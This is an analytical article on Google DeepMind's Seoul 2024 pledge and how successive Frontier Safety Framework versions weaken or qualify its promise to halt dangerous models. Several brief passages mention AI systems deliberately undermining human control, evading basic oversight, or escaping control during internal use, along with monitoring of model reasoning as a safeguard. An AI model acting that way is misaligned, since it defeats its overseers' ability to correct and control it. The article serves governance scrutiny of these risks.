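# Google DeepMind's Seoul pledge to halt development at intolerable risk, and its caveats

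## What did Google promise in Seoul, and which policy is meant to carry it out?

Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory, which develops its Gemini models. In May 2024, Google and fifteen other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises about severe risks from their most capable general-purpose AI systems. Each company promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not bring the model's risks below limits it had set beforehand.

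The company's policy on such risks is the Frontier Safety Framework. Google DeepMind has published four versions of it: 1.0 on 17 May 2024, 2.0 on 4 February 2025, 3.0 on 22 September 2025 and 3.1 on 17 April 2026. In version 2.0 the company added a caveat that some safety measures protect society only if the rest of the industry takes similar ones. This caveat may make the Seoul promise less firm.

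### The commitments of May 2024

The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the commitments on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit. The UK had hosted the previous summit at Bletchley Park six months earlier. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft from the United States, Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The official text lists the company as "Google", but the UK government's press release that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists it as "Google / Google DeepMind", so the signature covers the laboratory as well as its parent.

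Each company promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. More companies joined later. By November 2025, eight of the twenty signatories had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has eight numbered paragraphs. Paragraphs II, III and IV contain the promise about intolerable risk, and each depends on the one before.

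In commitment II, the companies agree to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They also agree to monitor how close a model is to a threshold, explain how they chose the thresholds, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. Home governments and other trusted actors should have some input on the thresholds.

In Commitment III, the companies agree to describe how they will find and apply mitigations, meaning measures that reduce risk, to keep risks within the thresholds. The text's two examples are changing how a system behaves and putting strong security around unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run).

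Commitment IV covers what a company does when a model's risks reach a threshold. As a general rule, companies will develop and deploy a model further "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". Residual risk is whatever remains after mitigation, and the company makes the assessment itself. In the extreme case, where no mitigation can bring the risks under the limits, companies promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

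The companies pledged to limit which models they develop, not only which they release. Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, described the commitment more narrowly at the close of the summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* quotes her as referring to "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models". The difference matters because an unreleased model can still leak, or cause harm through the company's own use of it. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize winner who led the international scientific report on AI safety, understood the companies to be promising to halt dangerous models "until they can make them safe". His reading fits the text, because the ban applies only while mitigations are inadequate.

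*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes commitment IV as a strong pre-commitment that puts preventing emergencies ahead of commercial pressure to deploy. That description is fair if we judge only the wording, which makes no exception for a model's benefits or competitors' conduct.

### How much room the text leaves

Other passages are looser, including a note that lets each company base its thresholds on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or something else. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains why the choice matters. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion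 per flight hour. A capability threshold describes what a model can do.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to settle a decision. But they want companies to derive those thresholds from risk thresholds, and as of mid-2024 they could find no company with a clear limit on the harm it would accept. Without such a limit, they write, it is unclear whether the capability thresholds keep risk to an acceptable level.

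The same note also states that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but does not specify by whom. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests, which makes it hard for third parties to verify that a model has crossed a threshold.

The preamble gives companies more latitude. Because the science is still developing, their approaches to the agreed outcomes "may evolve in the future", though a company must publicly disclose and explain any change. It is debatable whether this covers only methods, such as which tests a company runs. The preamble refers to approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", which include the promise to stop in commitment IV. A company could therefore argue that it may revise even that promise if it explains why.

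The text sets no penalty, and nobody is responsible for judging whether a company has kept its commitments. Governments may offer input and receive information. Bengio said at the time that the voluntary commitment would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Two years later, Anterola and colleagues still treat an oversight body with audit powers as something yet to be set up.

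Since the Seoul pledge, California has separately enacted SB-53, which provides for fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The US federal government has continued to rely on self-regulation. In September 2026, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Google and five other companies had signed a further pledge at the federal level, on independent audits and internal controls.

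*New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, an early commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes close to calling the Seoul text the best one could hope for, short of every company adopting the same specific policy. It also notes that the commitments do not settle where the thresholds lie or whether the mitigations are sufficient, which it considers "absolutely crucial" and hard to write into a commitment. Google has to settle both questions in its Frontier Safety Framework.

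### How the Frontier Safety Framework works

Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of the framework four days before the Seoul announcement. Lue (2024), in *Looking ahead to the AI Seoul Summit*, presented it on the eve of the meeting as the company's contribution to shared frameworks for managing risk. The evaluation non-profit METR includes it as the company's entry in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of policies related to the Seoul commitments.

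Neither version 1.0 nor 2.0 of the framework mentions Seoul. Google DeepMind linked the framework to the Seoul commitments in a blog post, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which accompanied version 2.0 a week before the Paris summit. The company called the commitments "an important step towards this collective effort", meaning common standards for evaluating AI safety, and hoped that the new version would add to the progress.

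The framework uses what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments", in which the company responds in a certain way if a model reaches a certain capability. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) sets out the steps, and one of its cyber thresholds shows how they work together.

A **Critical Capability Level (CCL)** is the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a given field through the main paths the company has identified. In version 2.0, a model reaches the CCL called "Cyber uplift level 1" when it can help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to cut the attackers' overall costs or resources by a factor of ten or more, compared with the AI technology of 2024. High-impact attacks include disrupting the key systems of a well-defended organisation and causing large-scale effects on critical national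 infrastructure.

**Evaluation and alert threshold.** The company regularly runs "early warning evaluations" on its most powerful models, giving each model extra software and tools so that the tests do not understate what it could do in practice. The alert threshold is a score indicating that the model may reach the CCL before the next round of tests. In version 1.0, the company aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines model size, data and algorithmic progress) and after every three months of fine-tuning. Version 2.0 has no fixed interval.

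When a model reaches the alert threshold for Cyber uplift level 1, staff assess how close it is to the critical capability level and what risk it poses, with outside experts if necessary. They then draw up a response plan, which one or more of Google's internal councils must review and approve. The plan may include a pause, but most plans focus on mitigations.

**Security mitigations** protect the model's weights from theft, which matters because a thief could strip out the safeguards. For Cyber uplift level 1, Google DeepMind recommends security at roughly the second of five levels on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND. That is fairly low for a model that could help people attack national infrastructure. The company reasons that cyber defence may improve as well, so the net harm from a theft is uncertain, and that this weighs against stricter security that would hold back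 innovation more.

**Deployment mitigations** limit misuse of the model once people can use it. They include safety training, filters and systems for detecting abuse. The company also writes a safety case, an argument that people outside the project can assess, showing how it has reduced the severe risks associated with the CCL. General release may go ahead only after a corporate governance body finds the safety case adequate, and the company keeps updating it afterwards.

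### What the thresholds measure

A CCL describes what a model can do "absent mitigation measures". A filter does not make the underlying model less capable, so a model that has reached Cyber uplift level 1 will generally still be at that level with all its safeguards on. Commitment IV requires residual risk to stay below the thresholds, and CCLs fit awkwardly with it because they don't measure the risk that remains after safeguards are applied.

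In practice, the pledge depends on the safety case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that company frameworks usually require a capability evaluation before mitigation and a residual-risk analysis or safety case after it. Google DeepMind's safety case must show that severe risks are "minimised to an appropriate level", but version 2.0 does not quantify "appropriate" or specify what probability or amount of harm would be intolerable.

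Stelling and colleagues argue that a framework should state the maximum risk a company will accept, as a probability and a severity, because otherwise the company defines acceptable risk implicitly through its choice of mitigations. All twelve companies they assessed scored below 25% on this criterion, so the gap is not unique to Google. Google also has a reason for not treating a Critical Capability Level (CCL) as the point of intolerable risk: it describes its CCLs as conservative and considers it unclear how far they would translate into real-world harm. However, an outsider with access to the model could test whether it had reached Cyber uplift level 1, but would have no published limit for judging whether the remaining risk was high enough for the Seoul promise to forbid the model altogether.

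### The hold clause of version 1.0

Google's framework at the time it signed in Seoul included a provision for stopping. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, if a model reached the evaluation thresholds before mitigations at the right level were ready, the company "would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols", such as "more precise early warning evaluations for a given CCL". Either step was meant "to ensure models will not reach CCLs without appropriate security mitigations", and that models already at a CCL "will not be deployed without appropriate deployment mitigations".

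So a hold was one of two options. The other, better testing, makes some sense because the alarm is designed to go off early. A finer test might show that the model is still well short of the CCL, leaving little reason to stop. But the clause let the company choose between the two and set no rule for when better testing was enough.

The statement of purpose is firmer than the options that precede it. It ties development to security and deployment to safeguards against misuse, much as commitment IV covers both developing and deploying. Its weak point is the word "appropriate", because Version 1.0 described five levels of security and four levels of deployment mitigation but left matching them to CCLs for future work. A reader in May 2024 could not have worked out which missing mitigations would trigger the hold clause. Version 2.0 partly filled this gap by recommending a security level for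 each misuse CCL.

The clause also deals with mitigations that are not ready yet, whereas the extreme case in commitment IV involves mitigations that cannot be applied. That case was plausible, because the highest deployment level in version 1.0 calls for high confidence that nobody can access a dangerous capability, and Google DeepMind described the technical means for this as "currently an open research problem". A hold could in principle last until someone solved the problem, but version 1.0 has no separate rule for a model that the company can never make safe enough.

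Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, the post that launched version 1.0, that a mitigation plan "should take into account the overall balance of benefits and risks". Weighing benefits is ordinary practice in risk management, and a company could use it to set its thresholds. Once the thresholds are set, though, commitment IV does not allow a model's benefits to offset risks above them.

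Version 1.0 of the framework was not yet fully in operation when Google signed. Dragan and colleagues called it exploratory and aimed to implement it by early 2025. In February 2025, Google reported that it had built the framework into its processes for evaluating frontier models such as Gemini 2.0.

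## What does the 2025 caveat say, and does it weaken the pledge?

The caveat is two sentences on the first page of version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). The company says that "certain mitigations" lose much of their social value unless developers apply them widely to AI systems with critical capabilities. It asks readers to treat these mitigations as "recommendations for the industry collectively", since its own use of them would protect society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. It adds that its "adoption of the protocols described in this Framework may depend on" whether organisations across the field adopt similar ones.

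The company makes a stronger claim in its second sentence than in its first. It first describes a measure as losing much of its value, which would still leave some, but then treats the measure as ineffective unless similar protection is in place everywhere.

The scope also widens, from "certain mitigations" to "the protocols described in this Framework". Google DeepMind never lists the mitigations it has in mind, but the protocols are clearly a much larger set. The opening line of version 2.0 defines the whole framework as a set of protocols, and the company uses the same word to introduce its thresholds, tests and response plans. On an ordinary reading, all of these and the hold clause may depend on what competitors do. The argument about social value does not apply to all of them. Google needs to test Gemini to find out whether it can help with a cyberattack, even if other companies don't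 test their own models.

### Where the same reasoning returns

Google DeepMind repeats the argument when it recommends security levels. It says the whole field should apply at least these levels to models at each CCL, and considers them "of limited social utility" if the whole field does not. It may also adjust a level for other reasons, such as when a model is not meaningfully more capable than widely available models that have not demonstrably contributed to severe risks, or when the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. The company adds that its actual security may often exceed the recommended levels.

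Google DeepMind's strictest recommendation is RAND level 4, for a model that can fully automate AI research and development at a competitive cost. *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025), a talk by METR's policy director, describes level 3 as strong enough to deter non-state hacking groups, and the levels above it as starting to address state attackers. Google DeepMind considers that the theft of such a model could be catastrophic, because a thief with enough computing power could soon build far more capable systems. It therefore recommends exceptional security, even if this substantially hinders innovation, but repeats its condition that the frontier AI field must take this on "as a whole", more pointedly here than for any other model.

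The section on deceptive alignment, the risk that AI systems deliberately undermine human control, contains a milder version of the caveat. Google DeepMind writes that effective mitigation requires safeguards on all AI systems that reach critical capabilities. It concludes only that the industry should adopt strategies against the risk, and does not make its own efforts conditional.

### A weaker hold clause

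Version 2.0 also loosened the rule for stopping. If staff judge that readily available mitigations may not be enough to address a model's risks, the response plan "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold" until adequate ones are available.

Version 1.0 (Google DeepMind, 2024) required the company to choose between a hold and additional protocols. Version 2.0 requires neither, and it omits the earlier aim that no model should reach a CCL without appropriate security. Both versions fall short of the outright ban in commitment IV.

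The older clause was hardly a binding promise either. A critique from the time, *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*, points out that version 1.0 often uses "aim" but never "commit". The newer clause also has a clearer trigger, because it applies whenever mitigations may be insufficient for the risk and does not rely on mitigation levels that version 1.0 left unassigned.

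Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, object to the word "may". They argue that it leaves Google DeepMind free to continue development and deployment even if it considers its own mitigations inadequate, and call the clause "an alarmingly toothless commitment".

They are right about development but overstate the point about deployment. General release of a model at a misuse CCL still requires an approved safety case, and that requirement isn't qualified by "may". It doesn't apply to internal use or to releases with significant restrictions on users. Only the hold clause covers those cases and further training.

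METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) is more generous, listing Google DeepMind's policy among the eight of twelve with conditions for halting deployment and the seven with conditions for halting development. But the list records only whether a policy has such conditions, so it doesn't distinguish policies under which a developer "may" halt from those under which it "will".

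### Is security a collective-action problem?

In the blog post that accompanied version 2.0 on 4 February 2025, Google DeepMind called keeping advanced AI systems secure "a collective-action problem", because one company's security measures lose much of their social value if others do not take similar ones. In such a problem, everyone would be better off if all contributed, but each contributor bears the full burden of its own effort and gets only part of the benefit. The company added that the necessary security would take time to build, so all frontier developers should work towards common standards. The post applies this argument only to security and does not mention that Google's own adoption of the framework may depend on others.

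An example with invented figures shows how strong the argument is. Suppose three labs hold equally capable models, and each has a 20% chance of having its model stolen in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all three stay safe is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%, so the chance of at least one theft is 48.8%. Now suppose a lab can cut its own chance to 2% by spending heavily on security.

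| Labs that improve their security | Chance of at least one theft in a year (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| None | 48.8% |
| One | 37.3% |
| Two | 23.2% |
| All three | 5.9% |

A lab that acts alone lowers the total risk by 11.5 percentage points. If the other two have already acted, the same spending lowers it by 17.3 points. The effect differs because one lab's security changes the total only if nobody steals a model from another lab. Acting alone therefore helps less when there are more labs. With ten, it would lower the total risk only from 89.3% to 86.8%.

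So Google DeepMind's factual claim is supported, at least for theft. The stronger claim, that its mitigations would be effective only if everyone provided similar protection, doesn't hold up, because a fall from 48.8% to 37.3% is well worth having if a theft could be catastrophic.

The calculation also treats one theft as just as bad as three, which favours the company's argument. If every theft puts a dangerous model into the hands of another group, the expected number of thefts matters more. That number falls from 0.6 to 0.42 a year when one lab acts, and each further lab lowers it by the same 0.18, whatever the others do. But thieves who fail at a well-protected lab might turn to a weaker one, and then acting alone would achieve less than the table shows.

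The argument is much weaker for a leading developer. If only one lab has such a model, its own security cuts the whole risk from 20% to 2% without anyone's cooperation. Google places itself near this position. On the day version 2.0 came out, Tom Lue, Google DeepMind's general counsel and head of governance, argued in Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) that the company had to be at the forefront of safety because it was at the forefront of capabilities, which is close to the opposite of waiting for others.

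Google is also better placed than most developers to put strong security in place. Painter says someone at a small developer told him that strong security might mean halting a 30-person team's work and moving everyone onto the problem. By contrast, he says, the companies writing these policies often employ many people who have defended systems such as email against foreign states.

If one of the three labs had never built its model, the chance of a theft would be 36.0%, barely lower than the 37.3% the lab could achieve through better security. So once rivals have equally capable models, the danger of theft gives a well-protected lab little extra reason to halt. But if nobody else has such a model, not building it reduces the risk to zero until someone catches up. Theft is also only one of the risks, and a lab whose model might escape its control during internal use can prevent that by halting,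 whatever its competitors do.

A more serious argument against halting alone is that a careful developer might let a careless one take the lead. Anthropic made a similar argument in 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the company's policy on catastrophic risks, Anthropic said that some of its commitments made sense only if other companies matched them, and that falling behind would be bad for safety. It dropped its commitment to pause and reframed RAND level 4 as an industry-wide recommendation, though it did not lower any existing mitigations. Google DeepMind did not make the argument about falling behind in its caveat or its blog post. Still, Anthropic had signed the same Seoul text, and its revision shows that this reasoning can lead a developer to drop a commitment to pause.

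### Johnston's objection and the best replies

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, raised an objection in the week version 2.0 came out. Companies were publishing their policies implicitly to fulfil the Seoul commitments. He asked whether he had missed something in those commitments that allowed a company to abandon its promises if others were doing worse.

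Johnston also asked whether a policy with such a disclaimer fulfils a commitment at all. He suggested that it might be closer to the safeguards Anthropic had once outlined for more dangerous models without binding itself to them. He did not object to a company publishing non-binding plans, but he wanted it to label them as non-binding.

One reply is that the Seoul text gives companies considerable freedom. They define their own thresholds and may consider deployment contexts and "other relevant risk factors". A company could arguably count rival models among those factors and set its thresholds by marginal risk, meaning the risk its model adds to what comparable models already pose. Companies may also revise their approaches if they publicly explain why.

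This reply would be stronger if Google DeepMind had used that freedom, but it made its adoption of the protocols as a whole potentially dependent on competitors' conduct, rather than building that conduct into its CCLs. The Seoul text also requires a public explanation when an approach changes, and a general warning in advance does not replace it. If Google dropped a protocol because a rival had none, it would still owe the public its reasons for that decision.

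The phrase "may depend" is also not an announcement of withdrawal. Google DeepMind published the clause together with stricter and more specific security recommendations, and reported the same day that it was already using the framework to evaluate its models. Nothing in version 2.0 indicates that the company had dropped a measure because of a competitor.

The best defence of the caveat is its candour. If a company would abandon burdensome safeguards once its rivals refused to adopt them, outsiders are better off knowing. Governments in particular could take the warning as a reason to set common rules.

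But a candid company could have been far more specific. AI Lab Watch, a project that scores AI companies on safety, discusses measures that would be good if every lab took them but would set back a lab that took them alone and be ineffective. It recommends that a lab commit to such measures if assured that all the other frontier labs will take them too, and explain what assurance would be enough. Google's clause contains no promise to adopt the protocols if others do, and it leaves open which organisations are "relevant", how similar their protocols must be and who would judge.

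Painter describes another model, the "escape clause" in METR's original proposal for policies of this kind. The clause would let a developer continue if it believed that the risk from AI was already intolerably high and that stopping would make things worse. The developer would have to notify the authorities, advocate state intervention, and make clear to its employees and the public that the danger was now real. Painter acknowledges that the details of these duties still need work.

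Google DeepMind attached no such duties to its clause. Elsewhere in version 2.0, the company says it aims to share information with governments if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety and sharing would help the development of safe AI. That covers part of what Painter describes, but the company could still stop following a protocol because of its competitors without telling anyone.

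By July 2026, Anthropic had partly adopted the labelling that Johnston wanted. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts recommendations for the whole industry in a separate section and has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors". Readers of Google's version 2.0 have to work out which passages are plans and which are recommendations for the industry.

### Contradiction, condition or choice of means?

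The caveat's wording, "may depend", is too vague to contradict commitment IV. The caveat does seem to introduce an exception for what competitors do, which commitment IV lacks. But Google DeepMind did not claim a right to develop a model whose risks exceed its thresholds. It could stop following the framework because its rivals had nothing similar, and still decide not to build such a model.

On a more charitable reading, the caveat concerns only the means of meeting the pledge. Google would still have to keep residual risk below its thresholds, and would reserve judgement only on whether a particular measure, such as RAND level 4, was a sensible way to do it. This reading fits the phrase "certain mitigations" and the narrower argument in the blog post, and it may well be what the company meant. But if Google decides against a measure because its rivals have not taken it, its own model becomes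 easier to steal. If the remaining risk is above the threshold, commitment IV requires Google either to find another mitigation that works or not to develop the model, and the caveat mentions neither option.

The collective-action argument cannot justify going ahead in that case, because it concerns the total risk to society from every lab's models, whereas the UK and Republic of Korea governments framed commitment IV around the risks that a company's own "model or system poses". In the invented example, poor security at two rivals leaves the total at 37.3% even after one lab has improved, while the chance that thieves will steal that lab's own model is 2%. Rivals' poor security reduces the benefit to society of the lab's effort without making its own model more dangerous. Only a threshold based on marginal risk would make the rivals relevant, and version 2.0 does not set its CCLs that way.

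The caveat is best read as making Google's fulfilment of the pledge conditional. The signatories agreed to show how they were meeting the commitments by publishing a safety framework. If Google's adoption of its framework may depend on competitors, so may its use of the published procedure for identifying a model that is too dangerous and deciding whether to stop. The pledge Google signed in Seoul still has no such condition, and a company cannot add one to a joint commitment through its own policy. But anyone who relied on version 2.0 to predict whether Google would keep the pledge had to guess how it would respond to less careful rivals. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) drops the conditional-adoption clause but still says that the whole industry must act, so the company did not need the clause to make that point.

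## What would stop a model under the current rules, and has any come close?

Version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework, which Google published in April 2026, does not directly require the company to stop developing a model. Google DeepMind lists the conditions under which it will accept a model's risk and leaves readers to infer what happens if a model doesn't meet them. Once a model has reached a critical capability level (CCL), the only condition on developing it further is that its weights are secure enough, and Google may judge them secure enough because the model's security matches that of comparable models. At least two Google models have reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks without reaching the CCL itself.

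### What changed after version 2.0

| | 2.0 (February 2025) | 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry caveat | Included, with the conditional-adoption clause | Included, without that clause | Same as 3.0 |
| Hold clause | A response plan "may involve" a hold | None | None |
| Test for accepting risk | A safety case before general release | Conditions for each type of CCL, introduced with "for example" | Similar conditions, without "for example" |
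| Who decides | Internal councils approve response plans; a corporate governance body reviews safety cases | An unnamed "governance function" reviews safety cases | An unnamed "governance function" reviews residual risk, including any safety case |

The words "hold", "halt" and "pause" do not appear in version 3.0 or 3.1. Staff still draw up a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold, and most plans still centre on mitigations. The one other option version 3.1 mentions is moving the alert threshold, which Google may do if the risks remain acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL. That is sensible if the alert came too early, but it is an odd replacement for a clause about stopping.

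*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), the company's announcement of version 3.0, describes a new CCL for harmful manipulation, safety reviews for some internal uses and a more detailed risk assessment. It does not mention that version 3.0 dropped the hold clause and the conditional-adoption clause. The Seoul text calls for companies to disclose and explain such changes. Google disclosed these two by publishing the new version but did not explain them in the announcement.

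In version 3.0, Google DeepMind gave its conditions only as examples of when it would accept a risk, so it could have accepted one on other grounds. Version 3.1 made the test firmer by dropping "for example". It also added Tracked Capability Levels, which cover significant but less than severe harm, and raised the recommended security for models at misuse CCLs.

However, the definitions of the CCLs became less exact. Version 2.0 defined Cyber uplift level 1 by a tenfold cut in attackers' costs. Since version 3.0, the definition has required a model to help with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. A definition based on harm is closer to what the Seoul signatories promised to limit. But Google does not say how much harm is severe, so it would be harder for an outsider to show that a model had reached the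 level.

### The test for a model that could help attackers

Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment. If the model has not reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL) or a Tracked Capability Level, the company treats its risk as acceptable for development and deployment. If it has reached a CCL, the conditions depend on what Google wants to do with it.

| What Google wants to do | Model at a misuse CCL | Model at a machine-learning research CCL |
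|---|---|---|
| Develop it further | Adequate security | Adequate security |
| Use it inside Google | Adequate security | Adequate security, plus adequate deployment mitigations if the use is high-risk |
| Release it outside Google | Adequate security and deployment mitigations | Adequate security and deployment mitigations |

If a model reaches Cyber uplift level 1 and Google wants to release it, staff build safeguards such as misuse monitoring and user verification, then try to break them. They estimate the remaining risk and write a safety case. The governance function must find that risk acceptable before the release.

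Google may skip the full capability assessment for small, private releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, if the governance function accepts the risk even assuming the model has reached a CCL. For later versions of a model, the company repeats the assessment only if the model has meaningfully improved and Google believes the improvement could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Under version 3.0, a meaningful improvement alone was enough to trigger a new assessment.

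Google also has to secure the model's weights. For Cyber uplift level 1, it now recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND level 2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. But it can accept the risk if it judges its existing security adequate for other reasons, or if it decides the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

If the safeguards failed badly in testing and nobody knew how to fix them, Google could not release the model generally, but it could keep training the model and let its employees use it, provided the weights were secure. Commitment IV, by contrast, covers development as well as deployment.

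Google has a reasonable defence here. Criminals cannot reach an unreleased model without stealing it, so theft is the main misuse risk. The company considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with misuse by its own staff. If that is right, a well-guarded model on Google's servers may pose little misuse risk, and the Seoul pledge would allow further work on it. However, this defence depends on how good the security is, which Google judges for itself.

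Google does not say what it will do if the security is inadequate too. It writes that it will deem the risk acceptable for further development "if" the conditions hold, not "only if". The natural inference is that development must stop until security improves, because the conditions would have little point if the company could ignore them. Still, Google is explicit that external deployments take place "only after" the governance function has accepted the risk, and it does not write the same about development.

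Who makes up the governance function matters for the same reason. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI, notes that the new governance section does not specify who can block a deployment. The section also does not specify who could stop a training run.

### How competitors' conduct enters the test

Although Google dropped the conditional-adoption clause, the acceptance test now gives competitors' conduct a specific role in two places.

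The marginal-risk clause applies to external deployment of models at misuse critical capability levels (CCLs). When Google estimates the remaining risk, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. Google reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if similar models are available with few safeguards.

As an invented example, suppose that releasing either Google's model or a rival's would lead to six serious cyberattacks a year, and releasing both would lead to seven, because most attackers need only one model. If the rival's model is already public, Google's release adds one attack a year. If it isn't, releasing the same Google model with the same safeguards adds six. Google could therefore find the risk acceptable in the first case and unacceptable in the second.

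The reasoning is sound for a single decision, since withholding Google's model would prevent only one attack. But it works badly when everyone uses it, because once both models are public, each company can say that its own adds only one attack a year, although the two together cause seven. Neither would then have much reason to improve its safeguards first.

The other place is the comparable-security clause, which covers both misuse and machine-learning research CCLs and affects development as well as release. Google may judge its security adequate if, for example, it matches or exceeds the security of other models with similar capabilities or risks. If three labs each had a model for which Google recommends RAND level 3, but all three had stopped at level 2, each could call its own security adequate by pointing to the other two, even though this would not make any of the models harder to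 steal.

Google doesn't have to use the clause this way. The clause gives matching other developers only as an example of why Google might find its security adequate, and the comparison would raise Google's standard if those developers had strong security. But Google sets no minimum level of security that other developers must meet for the comparison to be valid.

These clauses are narrower than the one they replaced. They also make it easier for Google to defend its reliance on competitors' conduct, because it has written marginal risk into its test for misuse instead of leaving a general warning on the first page. The drawback is that a competitor's carelessness can now count directly towards a finding that Google's own risk is acceptable.

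In a note to the test, Google also writes that mitigations should be proportionate to the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". Commitment IV does not provide for this balance.

### The test for a model that speeds up AI research

Google has two CCLs for models that improve AI development. A model reaches the acceleration level when Google has used it to speed up AI development and AI progress has accelerated substantially from historical rates as a result. Google recommends RAND level 3 security for such a model. A model reaches the higher level when it can fully automate AI development, and Google still recommends RAND level 4 security for it.

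The test for these models includes the comparable-security clause but not the marginal-risk clause. Google requires deployment mitigations for some internal uses as well as for external release, because a model that undermines human control could do harm without leaving the company. Its examples of high-risk internal use are building its security infrastructure and automating AI research. Further development again depends only on security. Google could therefore keep training a model that had reached the acceleration level without showing that its safeguards against loss of control work, as long as it did not put the model to high-risk use.

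Version 3.1 partly covers that danger at an earlier stage. Its Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness applies when a model might be able to get round basic oversight and Google cannot rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control. The company then assesses the risk periodically and may add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. It can also accept the risk if it judges the model very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies. But here too, Google does not have to put deployment mitigations in place before continuing development.

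In version 2.0, Google gave "2x" as an example of a substantial acceleration. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 omit the figure. It gave outsiders some idea of where the limit was, though Google may have had a good reason to remove it, since it was only an example and progress in AI is hard to measure.

The difference could matter soon. If programming takes up 30% of the time needed for AI research and AI makes it five times faster, the whole process takes 76% as long, so research is about 1.3 times as fast. Even instant programming would make research only 1.4 times as fast, because the other 70% of the work would take just as long. Both figures are well below 2x, but without the example, Google has to decide whether 1.3x counts as substantial.

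In October 2026, the company reported that it had not reached that point. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that some parts of the work were becoming automated while humans remained involved.

The two findings are compatible because AI can take over parts of the work without the overall pace rising, for instance if the remaining research problems have become harder. The CCL compares today's pace with the past, not with what Google could have achieved without AI.

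Version 3.1 allows Google to judge this CCL from information about its own progress. That is probably the best evidence available, but it is mostly private, so outsiders can do little to check whether the pace has risen.

If Google concluded that it had reached the acceleration level, it would not have to stop development. It would need RAND level 3 security, or a reason to consider its existing security adequate. It would also need a safety case for external releases and high-risk internal use.

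### Which models have come close

The clearest warnings have come from cyber tests. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), one Google model crossed the alert threshold for Cyber uplift level 1 but stayed below both of the cyber CCLs that Google then used. The tests included capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system, and challenges in skills such as reconnaissance and tool development.

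The *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* explains that Google assessed its next flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, under version 3.0. Gemini 3.1 Pro then also reached the cyber alert threshold. The model had not reached the CCL and mitigations remained active, according to the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* record kept by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' policies.

Successive models crossing the alert threshold isn't surprising if Google has set it well below the CCL. But these two results don't show how quickly Gemini was approaching the CCL, because Google rewrote the definition of Cyber uplift level 1 in September 2025.

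Google first gave Gemini 4 Argon to a select group of cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program, as Kovacs (2026) reported on 1 October in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*. Google said the model had found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide. It released Argon to developers and businesses worldwide in mid-October. Argon's safety report covers tests of the safeguards against cyber, chemical and biological misuse, including attempts to bypass them.

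Two weeks later, Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) introduced another model as Google's strongest, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity abilities. The Culled Criterion, a site that uses AI to help write its news, reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber Defense* (2026) that access was again limited to trusted defenders. It also reported that Google had measured Carbon's published scores with guardrails off. Testing without guardrails is the relevant condition for a CCL, but a high benchmark score does not establish that a model has reached one.

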